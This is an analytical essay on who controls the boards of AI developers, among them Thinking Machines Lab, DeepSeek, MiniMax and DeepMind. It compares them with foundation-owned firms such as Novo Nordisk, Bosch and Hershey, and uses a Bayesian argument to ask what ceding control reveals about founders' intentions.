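### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab. In spring 2025, while she was raising $2 billion, The Information saw documents for potential investors that gave her as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one.

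Murati has one more vote than all the other directors combined, so she always has a majority. On a board of five, she would win 5 to 4 if everyone else voted against her. Delaware law allows this because a company's charter can give one director more votes than another.

Even if investors filled every other board seat, Murati could outvote them on every decision, including whether to sell the company or fire its executives. Zuckerberg has only one vote of twelve on Meta's board, though he can replace directors who oppose him. Murati would be vulnerable only if stockholders could remove her from the board, and the founding team is reportedly protected against that by shares with 100 votes each. At that ratio, a class of stock needs just under 1% of the shares to have a majority of the votes.

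Investors had reasons to accept these terms. In *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), the venture investor Don Butler reasoned that a large company would probably pay one or two billion dollars just to hire Murati's team, so investors could expect to get their money back if the business failed. Another investor, Nnamdi Okike, doubted that the terms would spread, because he thought they defeated the purpose of having a board. Lawyers who spoke to The Information called this level of control unprecedented but thought it might be becoming more common, according to Palazzolo's *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*.

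All of this rests on draft terms, which later investors may have asked to change. The company declined to comment on the terms and has not published its charter. By November 2026 it was preparing to raise another $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, although a third of its team had left (Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*). In June Murati had argued publicly that AI has too few structural checks (Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). If the draft terms survived, her own board does not provide such a check.

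### Safe Superintelligence and Mistral

Much less is known about Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, seven months after the attempt to fire Altman. The founders said at the launch that their business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. They meant that they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, which does not determine who controls the company. It has since raised billions of dollars without disclosing who elects its directors. It has not announced a trust or nonprofit with power over its board, though it would have had good reason to publicize one.

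The founders of Mistral, the French developer, probably have control, but the public evidence for this is thin. The company has published more about its investors than about its voting rules. In September 2025 the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML bought about 11% of Mistral and received a seat on its strategic committee, where it has an advisory role. Bloomberg estimated at the time that each of the three founders, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, owned at least 8%. Stakes of that size would not give the three a majority without extra votes or an agreement with other stockholders. Mistral's legal form, the *société par actions simplifiée*, lets the founders and investors decide almost freely who appoints the management.

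### DeepSeek and the listed Chinese labs

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not need extra votes because he funded the lab with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, instead of outside money. According to Chinese company records, he held about 84% of DeepSeek in early 2025, directly and through partnerships. Under Chinese law, stockholders in a company of this kind normally vote in proportion to their capital. Changing the company's articles or merging it requires a two-thirds majority, so his stake was large enough for those decisions too. Outside investment after early 2025 could have reduced it.

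MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with different voting structures. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has shares with ten votes each. The Hong Kong exchange's rules at the time required holders of such shares to own at least 10% of the company between them when it listed. A founder who owns 10%, all in ten-vote shares, therefore starts with a majority of 52.6% (100 of every 190 votes).

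Hong Kong also limits founder control in ways that American exchanges do not. The extra votes end when the founder dies or leaves the board, the kind of sunset that Facebook proposed in 2016 and then withdrew. They also do not count in votes on the company's constitution or on its independent directors, who must make up at least a third of the board. Yan's extra votes therefore help him choose the other directors but not the independent ones, who are meant to supervise him.

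Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its shares carry one vote each. Its founders and their associates have agreed to vote together, but they hold well under half of the votes, so the other stockholders could outvote them by uniting. Zhipu does not meet the definition of founder control, but its founders gave up their majority to raise money, not to empower a disinterested body.

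Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, comes closer to Anthropic's design on paper. A group called the Alibaba Partnership nominates a simple majority of the company's directors. Stockholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the Partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Changing this arrangement takes 95% of the votes cast. But the partners are not disinterested, because they are mostly senior managers and have to own Alibaba stock.

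### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. They soon needed money, and the venture capitalist Peter Thiel provided £1.4 million of the first £2 million they raised. Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014, giving Thiel and other early investors a 5,000% return, according to Hal Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*.

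The founders wanted more than money from the sale. Before it closed, the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which Hodson revealed five years later. He reported that the agreement gave an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built, and one of his sources said that all three founders sat on the board. Neither company has published it.

This board probably never supervised anything. A former employee told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that it had never met. But Parmy Olson, the journalist who wrote that story, later described a single meeting in her book *Supremacy* (2024), held at SpaceX in 2015 with Musk among the guests. A working ethics board would have had authority over the decision the founders cared about most, but they still would not have ceded control, because they belonged to the board and it elected no directors.

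DeepMind set up one outside panel that worked for a while. In 2016 it invited public figures to review its work with British hospitals, and gave them a budget and the freedom to publish their findings. Google took over DeepMind's health business two years later, and the panel ended.

The founders' larger plan was to change DeepMind's legal form. They suggested a nonprofit structure because they thought a single corporation should not control such powerful AI, according to The Verge Today's account of Olson's 2021 report. They had in mind a company limited by guarantee, a British form that many charities use. Such a company has no shares, so nobody can gain control by buying stock. Its members promise to pay a small sum if it fails, and they usually elect its directors. Alphabet would have kept paying for the research and received an exclusive licence to the results, provided it did not use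 them for weapons or surveillance. In 2019 DeepMind registered new companies in Britain to prepare for the separation.

Google rejected the plan, telling DeepMind that it made no sense after all the money Google had spent on the lab, which lost £477 million in 2019. Alphabet also wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. In April 2021 Hassabis told employees on a video call that the talks were over. An ethics board would still review DeepMind's research, but it would consist mainly of senior Google executives, according to Fudzilla. Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, was a member.

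DeepMind's founders had very little to bargain with when they asked Google to keep funding the lab but give up control of it. Google had already bought DeepMind and owned all of its shares, so only Google could give away the right to appoint its directors. The founders could threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the lab and its research. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, wrote their plan into the company's first investment documents, so every investor knew about it before investing.

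Their experience suggests that timing matters as much as willingness. Founders who want a disinterested body to have control need to arrange it while they still have control themselves, and a private agreement with a buyer is a poor substitute for votes. A lab's present structure therefore may not reflect what its founders wanted.

It is less clear how much of their own power Hassabis and his colleagues were willing to give up. The published accounts do not establish who would have chosen the new company's members. If the founders had chosen them, the plan might have moved control from Google to the founders.

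DeepMind has since become more closely tied to Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab, under Hassabis. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of DeepMind chief executive for a role focused on science and long-term strategy, and nobody took over the title. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California. One of them called the change a small step in a gradual trend.

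### How many labs have ceded control?

| Type | Lab | Who chooses most of the directors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder control | xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Firm: securities filing |
| Founder control | Meta | Zuckerberg | Firm: securities filing |
| Founder control | DeepSeek | Liang, with about 84% in early 2025 | Fairly firm, but may be out of date |
| Founder control | MiniMax | Yan, apart from the independent directors | Fairly firm: ten-vote shares and exchange rules |
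| Founder control | Thinking Machines Lab | The founding team; Murati can also outvote the board | Press reports of draft terms |
| Founder control, probably | Mistral | Not published | Weak |
| Parent or investors | Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where Page and Brin have most of the votes | Firm |
| Ceded control | OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Firm: agreement with California |
| Mixed | Anthropic | The Trust, while the founders have 50.1% of the general vote | Firm: securities filing |
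| Mixed | Zhipu | Stockholders, with the founders' group short of a majority | Fairly firm |
| Mixed | Alibaba | A partnership of senior managers | Firm: company filings |
| Unknown | Safe Superintelligence | Not published | None |

A disinterested or nearly disinterested body chooses most of the directors at two of these twelve developers, or 17%. The proportion depends heavily on which developers are counted. It is two of three for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alone, and two of five with Meta and xAI added. Each smaller lab on the list lowers it further, and many more small labs could be added.

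The most useful list for judging founders' choices excludes Meta and Alibaba, whose founders settled the question of control long before they built AI models, and DeepMind, whose founders no longer had the choice. Of the nine labs that remain, two (22%) count as having founders who gave up control. A stricter count could be as low as zero, because the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the company it oversees and Anthropic's founders have kept most of the general vote.

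OpenAI and Anthropic are also not independent cases. Anthropic's founders had all worked at or with OpenAI before starting the company, so they knew its nonprofit structure firsthand. The labs have continued to share people, including Paul Christiano, who has served on both the Trust and the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may be more accurate to say that one group in San Francisco developed the idea of ceding control and tried it twice, which would make the count one of eight.

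Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, and he and Altman started OpenAI partly because they did not want Google to be the first to build AGI. In their 2017 email about control, Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk of his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship.

But a background at OpenAI has not reliably led founders to give up control. Musk, Murati and Sutskever all held senior positions there before starting their own labs. Musk kept control of his, Murati reportedly negotiated more power over her board than Zuckerberg has over Meta's, and Sutskever has not said who controls his.

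## Have founders outside AI handed control to a trust or foundation?

Founders have handed companies to foundations since at least the 1870s, and in Denmark foundations control several of the largest listed companies. Most of these founders acted late in life or in their wills. The foundation normally owns a large part of the company and wants it to make money that the foundation can give to charity. It is much rarer for a body with no share of the profits to elect the board of a company that depends on outside investors, as Anthropic's Trust does.

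### How an enterprise foundation works

An enterprise foundation is a nonprofit with no owners that holds controlling votes in a business. The business's founder usually creates it by donating shares and writing a charter that sets out its purpose, typically to keep the company going and to support charity. The foundation's board votes the shares and spends the dividends. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) describes the gift as irrevocable, so the founder's heirs cannot later sell the shares.

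J.C. Jacobsen set up Denmark's first industrial foundation, the Carlsberg Foundation, in 1876 to secure the future of his brewery and pay for scientific research, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*. It still controls Carlsberg, with 76% of the votes and a right to 29% of the profits. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has 77% of the votes and 28% of the profits at Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Both foundations hold shares with ten times as many votes as the ones the public can buy. Google and Meta use the same mechanism, but their founders hold the extra votes rather than a nonprofit.

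Bosch, the German engineering company, separates voting rights from profits almost completely. A charitable foundation, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, has a right to 94% of the profits. A separate body, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has 93% of the votes and a right to 0.01% of the profits. The Bosch family has the other 7% of the votes. Anthropic's Class T share, which elects directors but earns nothing, works in much the same way.

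The table compares these companies with the optics maker Carl Zeiss and three American cases. Most of its figures come from Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*.

| Company | Who has the votes | That body's share of profits | Who picks its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Foundation, 77% | 28% | Mostly its own board; employees elect some |
| Carlsberg | Foundation, 76% | 29% | The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters |
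| Bosch | Industrietreuhand, 93% | 0.01% | Its existing partners |
| Carl Zeiss | Foundation, 100% | 100% | Ministers of two German states |
| Hershey | School trust, about 80% | About 27% | Its own board |
| Patagonia | Purpose trust, 100% | 2% at most | The founder's family |
| Mozilla | Foundation, 100% | 100% | Its own board |

Carlsberg's foundation is the most independent of its company by this measure. A scientific academy elects the foundation's directors from its own members, so neither the brewery's managers nor Jacobsen's descendants choose them. At several of the others, sitting members choose their successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Morley and colleagues compare the trustees' method to how nonprofit hospitals choose their directors.

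Founders can often serve on the foundation's board. Danish law requires at least a third of the board's members to be independent of the founder and the founder's family. German law has no such rule, and a founder can be the only board member.

Public authorities also supervise these foundations in most of Europe. The authorities can usually remove board members who neglect the foundation's purpose, but they cannot overrule its companies' business decisions. Denmark tightened its rules in 1984 after a government survey found that 64% of enterprise foundations had given nothing away in 1982. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable regulator. OpenAI's Foundation answers to two state attorneys general, though Eldar and Ørberg say enforcement by such officials is often weak.

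Even if a founder's gift is irrevocable, the foundation can sometimes undo the arrangement by selling the company. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, owned all of the drug company Wellcome after its founder died in 1936. The trust began selling shares in 1986 and sold the last of them to Glaxo in 1995, because its trustees thought keeping so much of its money in one business was too risky. Danish regulators have also approved some such sales.

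### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to replace most of Novo Nordisk's board in November 2025. The company had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had joined the board as an observer in May, when the company announced that its chief executive would leave. According to the foundation's *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*, the foundation planned to nominate him as a director in 2026, for two or three years.

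The foundation and the company's board then disagreed about how much else should change. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive overhaul, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors*. Chair Helge Lund and six other directors left at a special meeting on November 14, where stockholders elected Sørensen chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025). BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that some investors protested, but stockholders other than the foundation held only 23% of the votes and could not have stopped the changes.

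OpenAI's board also had the legal power to change the company's leadership in 2023, but employees and Microsoft forced it to take Altman back. Novo Nordisk's foundation was probably in a stronger position because the company did not depend on a single partner that was offering to hire its staff. The foundation also wanted much the same thing as other stockholders, a more profitable company, even if some disliked its methods. A body that wanted to delay a profitable product for safety reasons would probably meet much more resistance.

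Sørensen was Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. Other former executives of the company have also sat on the foundation's board. They may know the business better than outsiders would, but with them on the board, a foundation can be legally separate from its company and still have close ties to the company's former management.

### Do foundation-owned companies do well?

*Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy* (Thomsen, 2013) reports that foundation-owned companies make up 5% to 10% of the Danish economy, depending on the measure. They account for most of the value of the Danish stock market and most of the country's corporate research spending. Nearly 1,000 of Denmark's about 300,000 active businesses are foundation-owned, so this kind of control is uncommon even in Denmark, though it is common among the largest companies.

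The evidence so far does not show that foundation-owned companies do badly. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) studied the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the rest. Economists had reasons to expect worse performance. Nobody on a foundation's board gets richer if the company does well, no outsider can take over the company and replace its managers, and the foundation may refuse to sell new shares for fear of losing control.

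*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared 97 listed foundation-owned companies around the world with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industries. The study covered 296 companies in all, between 2001 and 2020. The foundation-owned companies had higher profits relative to their assets, and investors valued them more highly. Founders choose this structure for reasons that are hard to measure and that may also affect performance, so Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that foundation ownership is competitive.

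Foundation-owned companies also seem to last longer. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues followed 394 of them in Denmark from 2003 to 2012, along with about 50,000 other companies. They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survive past age 40, compared with 10% of the others.

Much of that gap may arise because founders typically set up a foundation about 30 years after starting the company. A company that fails in its tenth year has usually had no chance to become foundation-owned, so its failure counts against the other group. Comparing only companies that reached age 30 removes part of this problem. Even then, about 70% of the foundation-owned companies were still going at 60, compared with 20% of the others. But founders may also choose foundations for companies that are already sturdy. In a separate comparison with family-owned companies, the foundation-owned ones were not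 significantly less likely to close or be taken over.

Foundations have also paid for much of this research. The Carlsberg Foundation and several others funded the 2025 study, and Thomsen holds a professorship that the Novo Nordisk Foundation endowed, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Center for Enterprise Foundations*. I wouldn't dismiss the results for this, since they rest on accounting data, but more studies by people without such funding would help.

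Researchers also disagree about why these companies do well. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, credit a sense of purpose. Eldar and Ørberg reply that most foundation-owned companies pursue profit much as their competitors do, and that only the foundation has a charitable mission. Their example is Novo Nordisk, whose foundation refused to sell the company in the 1990s and 2000s. The company kept working on a type of diabetes drug that several rivals had abandoned, which eventually led to Ozempic and Wegovy. Eldar and Ørberg attribute the decision mainly to the foundation's interest in long-term income.

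If they are right, the Danish record is of little use for judging AI labs. It suggests that a company can prosper for a long time under a foundation that wants it to make money, whereas the AI labs' founders wanted a body that would sometimes tell the company to make less.

### Hershey, Patagonia and Mozilla

American founders have had a strong legal reason not to copy Jacobsen. Since 1969, a private foundation (a charity funded by one or a few donors) has generally had to limit its stake in any business to 20% of the votes. If it does not sell the excess in time, it faces a tax of up to 200%. A newer exception lets a foundation own a business outright, but only if it has all the votes and the business pays out all its net operating income. A company that needs outside investors could not use it. Foundation control is therefore rare in the United States partly because of tax law, and not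 necessarily because American founders are less willing to give up control.

In 1918, long before the 1969 law, the chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave his stock in the company to the trust of a school for orphaned boys. He and his wife, Catherine, who had no children, had founded the school in 1909. He remained the company's chairman until 1944, the year before his death. The company has had outside investors since it listed its shares in 1927, but the trust has kept control. The trust is exempt from the 20% limit because tax law treats it as an organisation that supports a school.

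In 2002 the trust tried to sell the company. More than half of the trust's money was in Hershey stock, and its board wanted to spread the risk, as Wellcome's trustees had. Employees and local residents feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, won a court order blocking the sale. The trust's board then voted 10 to 7 to drop the plan and turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing gum company.

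The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later used share prices to estimate, in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), that this had cost stockholders about $2.7 billion in total, including $850 million for the trust. They argued that the state had protected local jobs at the expense of the children the trust was supposed to help. People who care more about the town than the share price may disagree. The trustees could not undo Hershey's arrangement on their own, because an elected official intervened. OpenAI's nonprofit met similar opposition when it proposed to give up control in 2024.

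Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, gave away his outdoor clothing company, worth about $3 billion, in September 2022, at 83. His family put all the voting stock into the Patagonia Purpose Trust, which was set up to keep the company to its environmental values. They gave the nonvoting stock, 98% of the total, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the company's spare profits on conservation.

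The Chouinards gave up nearly all the money but kept a good deal of influence. Patagonia announced that the family would elect and oversee the trust's leaders and stay on the company's board. Measured by who selects the controlling body's members, they gave up much less control than Jacobsen did.

Tax helps explain why there are two bodies. Eldar and Ørberg point out that Holdfast does not manage the company, so its income counts as passive and escapes income tax. The family paid about $17.5 million in tax on its gift to the trust, but could have owed hundreds of millions if it had sold the company. But tax alone cannot explain the gift, since the Chouinards would have been far richer if they had sold Patagonia and paid the tax.

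Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, is the nearest case in the technology industry. It grew out of Netscape, an early browser company that AOL had bought. When AOL gave up on the browser in 2003, it provided $2 million to start the Mozilla Foundation. Two years later the foundation created Mozilla Corporation to run its commercial activities. The foundation owns all of the corporation and appoints its directors.

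At Mozilla, as at OpenAI, a technology nonprofit set up a company, and the same people have led both. Mitchell Baker, one of Mozilla's founders, chaired the foundation while she was the company's chief executive. But Mozilla's founders had no valuable shares to give up, and the company has never had outside stockholders. Google is a powerful business partner, though, because it provides most of the company's revenue by paying to be Firefox's default search engine.

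### The New York Times

A trust can elect most of a company's directors without taking control away from the founder's family. At the New York Times Company, public stockholders elect 30% of the board. Holders of a second class of stock, which makes up less than 1% of the shares, elect the other 70%, and a trust holds about 95% of that class. Lichtenberg names the newspaper as one of the models for Anthropic's share structure.

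The trust's main stated aim is to protect the newspaper's independence, which sounds much like the aim of Anthropic's Trust. However, its beneficiaries are the descendants of Adolph Ochs, who bought the paper in 1896, and its trustees are family members, including the paper's publisher, A.G. Sulzberger. The trust keeps the heirs' votes together so that no branch of the family can sell its shares to an outsider. It is a form of family control, because the people who choose the directors come from the founding family and have a financial stake in the company, though it may well protect good journalism.

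### When founders give up control, and why

Many founders set up foundations to settle who would run the company after them. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues list several common reasons, such as having no children, or none willing or able to take over. In Denmark, high taxes on private wealth gave founders another reason. Jacobsen had run his brewery for 29 years when he created his foundation, and he left the brewery to it in his will after a long quarrel with his son. Chouinard waited 49 years before handing over control of his company. The present structure of Robert Bosch's company dates from 1964, 22 years after his death.

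These founders personally gave up relatively little. A founder who bequeaths control never has to obey the trust or foundation that receives it. Chouinard could expect to live under his trust for some years, but his family chooses the people who run it.

A few founders did act earlier or stay in charge afterwards. Hershey led his company for 26 years after giving away his stock. Ernst Abbe, Carl Zeiss's business partner, created the Zeiss foundation in 1889 and transferred his shares to it two years later, but stayed in management until 1903. Hans Christian Hagedorn co-founded one of the two Danish insulin makers that later merged into Novo Nordisk. The company got a foundation in 1926, three years after it started, and Hagedorn ran the company for decades.

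The AI founders acted even earlier, when their organisations were new and most of Anthropic's founders were in their thirties. They expected to keep running the company under a board that could dismiss them, and were not looking for a successor or planning their estates. They accepted a bigger personal risk than Jacobsen or Bosch did, at least on paper. But they gave up control before anyone knew what it would be worth, whereas Hershey and Chouinard gave away companies that had already made them rich.

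### What is unusual about the AI labs

At Bosch, a very large company, a body with almost no claim on the profits has held the votes for sixty years. There are also precedents for boards that choose their own members and for founders who stay on as managers. The OpenAI Foundation has a large stake in the company it controls and looks much like a Danish foundation, except for its power over safety.

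Such bodies less often exist to restrain the business. Eldar and Ørberg describe 15 nonprofit-controlled companies in continental Europe, and 13 of them have no social mission of their own. The exceptions are DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies the safety of ships and other equipment, and Triodos, a Dutch bank that lends to environmental and social projects. The 15 companies are examples, not a full count, but Eldar and Ørberg also say that companies of this kind are not prevalent in Europe.

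Triodos is probably the closest precedent for Anthropic's Trust. A foundation holds all the bank's voting shares so that investors cannot push it away from its mission, and investors buy receipts that entitle them to a share of the profits. But those investors elect the foundation's board, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. Triodos is also much smaller, with equity of a little over €1 billion, while the public paid $94 billion for Anthropic's shares in a single offering.

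Novo Nordisk shows that outside investors will put very large sums into a company that a foundation controls. At its peak in 2024, the company was worth over $600 billion, and shareholders other than the foundation owned 72% of it. However, it grew mostly by reinvesting its profits. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues think that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their expansion this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to keep raising money, and each round gives investors a chance to ask for changes.

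Eldar and Ørberg consider this the most dangerous combination, because investors have both a reason to oppose the social mission and the means to do so. They think the law puts too much weight on whether a nonprofit is independent of its founder. A founder's influence, they say, is mostly harmless and often useful unless the founder also has a financial stake in the company. The Chouinards gave away their stake. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of theirs, but at the time of the offering they still had a large stake and their majority of the general vote. None of the older companies described here has both a disinterested body that elects most of the board and founders with such a large stake and so many votes.

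## What does the rarity of giving up control reveal about founders' intentions?

The rarity of ceded control reveals little by itself about founders' intentions. Giving up control is strong evidence of commitment to a mission only if committed founders are much more likely than others to do it. That inference is plausible for Anthropic's founders, although their special share has made the evidence harder to interpret. It is less convincing for OpenAI's founders, who began with a nonprofit and never had controlling shares to give up.

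The argument from rarity starts from the fact that founders value control. Zuckerberg has kept his voting majority at Meta for more than a decade, and only Musk's own votes can remove him as SpaceX's chief executive. Hardly any founders let a disinterested body choose most of their directors. Those who do must have an unusual reason, and the most obvious one is that they want to be held to the mission even when they lose money or power as a result. This section calls founders with this motive "committed".

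The inference from rarity to intention is the weak step, because founders can give up control for many reasons, including taxes, bad advice or a wish to look good.

### Why rarity alone proves nothing

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update a probability after new evidence. Applied to a founder who cedes control, it is

odds of commitment afterwards = odds beforehand × P(cedes | committed) / P(cedes | not committed)

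The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often committed founders cede control with how often other founders do.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 10,000 founders are committed. If 5% of them cede control, and so do 0.5% of the other 9,000, then 50 committed founders and 45 others cede control. A founder who cedes control therefore has about a 53% chance of being committed, compared with 10% for all founders.

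Suppose that 0.95% of both groups cede control. Ceding control is exactly as rare as before, at 95 founders in 10,000, but it no longer distinguishes the groups, so the probability stays at 10%. Suppose instead that ceding control also wins recruits or goodwill, so 2.5% of the uncommitted founders do it. Then 225 uncommitted founders cede control along with the 50 committed ones, and the probability is only 18%.

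| Committed founders who cede | Other founders who cede | All founders who cede | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a founder who cedes is committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.95% | 10 | 53% |
| 0.95% | 0.95% | 0.95% | 1 | 10% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.75% | 2 | 18% |

Rarity does affect how strongly ceding control can indicate commitment. If 10% of founders are committed and 20% cede control, at most half of those who cede can be committed, even if every committed founder cedes control. When ceding control is rarer than commitment, this limit disappears and everyone who cedes could be committed, but rarity alone doesn't show that they are.

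Nobody knows the real percentages, and two or three cases are far too few to estimate them. The argument has to rest on how much founders value control and what else could lead them to give it up.

### What is control worth to founders?

Ceding control is better evidence that founders care about the mission if it costs them a lot, because founders who don't care will rarely pay that much to look as if they do. Economists estimate this cost in two main ways.

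One way to measure the value of control is to look at sales of large blocks of stock. Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, compared the price that buyers paid for a controlling block with the market price of ordinary shares after the announcement. In January 1999, for example, the investment company of brothers Sami and Yuli Ofer bought 53% of Israel Corporation at 508 shekels a share. After the announcement, the shares traded at 363. The Ofers paid 40% extra on 53% of the stock, so control was worth about 21% of the company's total value.

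Across 412 such sales in 39 countries in the 1990s, control was worth an average of 14% of a company's equity, or 10% if every sale counts equally. National averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. Control can have a negative value because it ties up the owner's money in one company and can hurt the owner's reputation if the company does badly. In the United States, the figure was only 1.8%, or 3.5% after adjusting for differences in the value of ordinary shares under the old and new owners.

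The other method uses price gaps between shares with different voting rights. *The value of corporate voting rights and control* (Nenova, 2003) applied it to 661 dual-class companies in 18 countries. The result for the United States, reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Voting Rights*, was 2.0%, close to the figure from block sales. The two methods' estimates differ widely for some other countries, such as Australia, where block sales give 2% and share prices give 23%.

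At Anthropic's offer valuation of about $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, and 3.5% would be about $52 billion. These are large sums even for founders whose combined stake was worth $139 billion. But the founders had agreed by 2023 to cede control, when the company was worth a tiny fraction of $1.5 trillion, so the price looked much smaller then.

Both methods may understate how much a founder values control. Suppose a founder values running the company at $200 million, but the best buyer would pay only $20 million extra for control. If the shares are worth the same to both, they will not make a deal, and the $200 million will not appear in the data, because block sales include only owners who were willing to sell.

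Even when a sale happens, the price mainly reflects what control is worth to the buyer. Dyck and Zingales model the measured value of control as a weighted average of the benefits to each side, and their estimates imply weights of about 63% for the buyer and 37% for the seller. A buyer may pay for the chance to steer contracts to its other businesses, but not for the founder's satisfaction in running something they built. Dyck and Zingales accept that control has a "psychic" value but doubt that it explains premiums of millions of dollars. That is more reasonable for investors who trade blocks of stock than for founders, since Wasserman's start-up data suggest that founders may accept a lower valuation to keep control.

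Share prices can also miss much of the value of a vote. Bigelli and a colleague used a more detailed method to estimate the average value of a voting right in Italy at about 46%, compared with 20% using the usual price gap and 1.3% using Nenova's method. But the sales that Dyck and Zingales studied are old, and control may have become less valuable since. In *International private benefits of control*, Nguyen and Liu (2011) extended the work to 1999–2007 and found that the value of control had fallen significantly.

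Even if giving up control were a great sacrifice, that would not settle what founders intend, because those committed to safety may find it as hard as selfish founders do. Control lets them decide when a model is safe to release, which they care about more than anyone. Wanting control is also not necessarily selfish. *The Determinants of the Block Premium and of Private Benefits of Control* (Albuquerque and Schroth, 2009) found that controlling stockholders take large private benefits but also create value.

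Committed founders have a good reason to cede control mainly if they don't trust themselves or their successors to judge well under future commercial pressure. Anthropic's example of a company that skimps on safety tests to beat its rivals fits this motive well. Uncommitted founders wouldn't have this worry, so ceding control because of it would distinguish committed founders from uncommitted ones even if both valued control equally.

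### Other reasons to give up control

OpenAI's founders had practical reasons to start a nonprofit. Donors could deduct their gifts from their taxes, and the founders had no product to show investors. They also had to recruit researchers whom Google could pay far more. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk in an email that OpenAI later published that sharing all of its research was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". The email was about openness, not control of the board, so it is only indirect evidence, but it shows that the founders considered how a public-spirited policy would affect hiring.

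*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that OpenAI never deliberately chose to put a mission-minded board above its investors. OpenAI was already a nonprofit when it created a company for investors in 2019, and its legal status probably required its directors, or people they appointed, to run that company. This fits the 2017 emails, in which OpenAI's founders were ready to move to a for-profit company that some of them would control.

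That explanation does not fit Anthropic, which took investors' money from the beginning and could have done so without a trust. Anthropic may have gained a reputation for safety that helped it hire researchers and attract cautious customers. It said it created the Trust because AI might harm outsiders, but a founder who wanted only the reputation would have given the same reason.

Such a structure can also put investors off. Fried and Reiter recount that OpenAI warned its investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Anthropic gave its stockholders more protection by letting them override the trustees, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". This power made the Trust more acceptable to investors, but it also made creating the Trust a weaker sign of commitment, since the founders were giving investors a way to override the trustees.

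Shared beliefs could also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic made similar choices. The founders of the two labs came from the same circle, and some of the first trustees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. One trustee, Zach Robinson, was interim head of Effective Ventures US, which supports several of the movement's projects. Another, Neil Buddy Shah, had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close links to the movement, according to Lichtenberg.

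These beliefs are consistent with commitment, because people who think AI could cause a catastrophe have good reason to want a safety mission to bind them. But less committed founders might go along with an idea that their friends and colleagues admire.

Founders risk less if they give control to people they trust. Anthropic chose its first trustees, and a founder who cared only about power could have filled such a body with loyal friends. An uncommitted founder is therefore more likely to cede control. But the friends would choose their own successors, and nobody can be sure what those successors would do.

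The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's is the best example of this risk. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board with a majority of independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the company's "social mission". For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disagreements privately. In July 2021 the directors, under a chair whom nobody in 2000 could have had in mind, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would stop licensing its ice cream for sale in Israel. Years of lawsuits and boycotts followed. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights, so the directors ended up with the opposite of what they wanted. (Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

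Anthropic's founders therefore took a real gamble on the Trust, even if they liked its first members.

Founders who ceded formal control at AI labs kept influence that does not depend on votes. Support from employees and business partners brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, and founders who expect similar support give up less control than a charter suggests.

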